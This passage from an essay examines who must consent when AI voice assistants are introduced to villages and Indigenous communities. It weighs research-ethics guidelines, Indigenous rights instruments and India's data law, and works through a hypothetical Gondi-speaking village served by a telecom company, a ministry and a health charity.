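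The gatekeeper may not consent on anyone else's behalf, so researchers still need each participant's consent, normally before that person receives the treatment or answers any questions. An ethics committee may waive individual consent only if the trial would otherwise be unfeasible and the risk is minimal. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), written with the World Health Organization, also state that a leader's permission never replaces an individual's consent.

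Researchers who randomise radio stations have a good argument for waiving individual consent, but those who test an assistant usually do not, because the assistant can ask every caller for consent before giving any advice.

Researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble finding a gatekeeper with legitimate authority over a municipality or social group, and were unsure how far such authority went. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* quotes the drafters of the Ottawa Statement acknowledging that people from poorer countries had too little part in writing it.

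The larger gap is that both sets of guidelines apply only to research. A charity that tests an assistant in 20 villages must satisfy an ethics committee, while a company that launches one in 10,000 villages and never studies the results does not have to. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that the Ottawa Statement also fits poorly when researchers evaluate a programme that someone else has already decided on. If every village will get the programme but they cannot all get it at once, there is little wrong with drawing lots to decide who goes first. That seems right about the lottery, but it does not settle whether anyone should have asked the villages about the programme.

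| Norm | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration | Governments, but legally only where other law gives it force | People who are not Indigenous |
| ILO Convention 169 | Governments that have ratified it | Indigenous peoples in other countries, and everyone who is neither Indigenous nor tribal |
| Ottawa Statement and CIOMS guidelines | Researchers, mainly through ethics committees, funders and journals | People who use a service that nobody is studying |
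| India's data protection law | Organisations that process digital personal data in India, or do so elsewhere to offer goods or services there | People whom an assistant persuades without using their data |

### Should a village have to agree?

These norms leave out most newly online people, but it is hard to see why they should be extended to require every community's consent before an assistant arrives. Broadcasters did not ask listeners for consent or give villages a veto over radio, and people choose whether to call an assistant. A similar rule for radio might have kept the family-planning campaign in Burkina Faso off the air.

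The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the Rwandan radio station RTLM did not ask for its listeners' consent either. Opponents can also answer a broadcast more easily than a private conversation. But these concerns are a better argument for requiring operators to publish their sponsors and instructions than for requiring every village to vote before anyone may call.

Requiring a vote could also be paternalistic. Londoners can use ChatGPT without their neighbours' approval. Requiring a Zambian village to vote first because its people have seen little media would treat them as simpler than other people, which Arora says they are not, and no experiment has established that they are easier to persuade. Asking people what they want is not paternalistic in itself, but it becomes so when outsiders refuse to accept a yes or expect villagers to understand an assistant better than Londoners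 do. Better reasons for asking a community include a people's right to govern itself and effects that individuals cannot avoid.

Leaders may also decide for people who disagree with them. A chief might refuse an assistant because it could weaken his influence over women, as radio seems to have done in Mali. Organisers can hold separate meetings for women and young people, use secret ballots and interview people in private. These steps are consistent with the UN Declaration, which guarantees its rights equally to men and women. However, outsiders who dictate how a community decides are interfering with the self-government they claim to respect. That interference seems worth accepting if the alternative is that a few old men decide what everyone else may hear.

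The hardest cases arise when a group's refusal deprives a member of information. A girl who wants to know about contraception would lose most if the elders turned an assistant away. International human rights law gives individuals the right to seek information, and a vote by their neighbours should not cancel it. A sensible division is to let the community decide about things its members must share, such as an antenna, a loudspeaker in the square or a programme that replaces the local nurse. Adults should decide for themselves whether to call a number from their own phones.

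When the Marubo limited the hours of their shared antennas, they inconvenienced some members but cut nobody off. Refusing the antennas would have left everyone in those villages without a connection, including people who wanted one. An Indigenous people may have the right to refuse antennas on its own land, but the refusal should expire after a year or two so that members who disagreed can reopen the question.

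### Peoples who refuse all contact

The Marubo live in Brazil's Javari Valley, which is also home to groups that avoid all outsiders. Since 1987, Brazil has had a policy of not seeking contact with such peoples. Officials protect the land, watch from a distance, and intervene only in emergencies or if a group approaches them first. India also bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have repeatedly driven visitors away with arrows. Both policies are mainly meant to prevent disease. Isolated peoples have little immunity to infections such as measles and influenza, and earlier contacts killed a large part of some groups.

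Peoples who have refused outside contact cannot give informed consent to an assistant, because explaining the internet to them would require that contact. Their refusal should stand even if they do not know what they are turning down. It does not need to be as well informed as consent, because it leaves them as they were rather than permitting someone to intrude. Many isolated groups also know something about outsiders, including that their grandparents fled from them.

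The policy of avoiding contact with isolated groups can harm individuals. A young woman in such a group might want medicine or a different life, and nobody can ask her. Governments accept this because trying to ask could kill her whole family. The argument does not apply to a village that has listened to the radio for decades, because people there can say what they think about an assistant and asking them does no harm.

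### One village, three operators

Suppose a village in central India has 400 adults, half of them women, and many households speak Gondi, a tribal language that is not one of India's 22 officially recognized languages. A telecom company offers a free phone line with a voice assistant, funded by advertising. From May 2027, India's data law will require the company to give users a privacy notice, but not in Gondi. If the company is only selling a service, neither the UN Declaration nor the research guidelines place any duty on it.

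The company should do more than the law requires. It could play each caller a short notice in Gondi or Hindi naming the advertisers, and still answer callers who refuse to have their conversations stored. It does not need the headman's permission for people to call. If it also wants to play the assistant through a loudspeaker on market days, it should ask the village, because people in the square cannot choose individually whether to listen.

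People cannot judge the assistant until they have used it, so the company begins with a free month and a demonstration in which the assistant argues both sides of a harmless question. The company then stops the service for a week, during which someone who earns nothing from sign-ups asks each person, out of their relatives' hearing, whether they want it back. Continuing the service unless people objected would treat silence as consent. The pause also lets people notice whether they miss the assistant and discuss its advice with one another.

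A year later the state's agriculture ministry takes over the line. The number and the voice are the same, so callers may not realise that anything has changed. But a woman who told an advertising service about her debts has not agreed to tell the government. The ministry should tell callers that it now runs the line, ask each of them for consent again, and not take over the records of earlier conversations. It should also promise that refusing will not affect anyone's subsidies, and keep the list of users from the officials who pay those subsidies.

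The ministry also wants to close the office of the farm adviser who visits the village. No villager can opt out of the closure individually, so the decision belongs to the whole village. In India the natural body to make it is the gram sabha, an assembly of all the village's registered voters. In designated tribal areas, a 1996 law requires the assembly to approve development programmes before the village council carries them out. India has not ratified ILO Convention 169, but it voted for the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, under which the ministry would seek the Gond people's consent through institutions they choose themselves. They may prefer their own council to the gram sabha.

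Suppose that 90 per cent of the men vote for the change because they hold most of the phones, and 70 per cent of the women vote against it because the adviser comes to the house. The proposal passes with the votes of 180 men and 60 women, or 60 per cent of the village. Counting the women's votes separately shows that most of them refused, which is not visible in the total. Keeping the adviser alongside the phone line solves the problem, because it gives the men their assistant without taking anything from the women.

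Finally, a health charity takes over the line and uses it for research. In 30 of 60 villages, chosen by lottery, the assistant recommends the HPV vaccine to parents, and in the other 30 it discusses only farming. The Ottawa Statement and the CIOMS guidelines now apply. Before the first call about the vaccine, the charity needs an ethics committee's approval and each parent's consent. It should also consult the villages, and get the council's permission if the trial could substantially affect their interests. A mother who refuses stays out of the trial even if the council agrees. If the council refuses, she cannot join, but she can still ask a nurse about the vaccine.

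The charity would do better to tell parents in both groups that the line may recommend a vaccine than to describe the study vaguely, even though the warning could weaken the assistant's effect. The comparison between the groups remains fair, and it measures what the assistant achieves when people know its purpose, as they would have to in an honest service.

Each operator should ask for consent again when the sponsor or the purpose changes, and before giving advice on anything irreversible. Asking before every sowing tip would teach people to say yes without listening. A refusal should not be permanent either. Some people who refuse in the first year will later use an assistant in town or hear about one from a cousin, and may then want to try it themselves.
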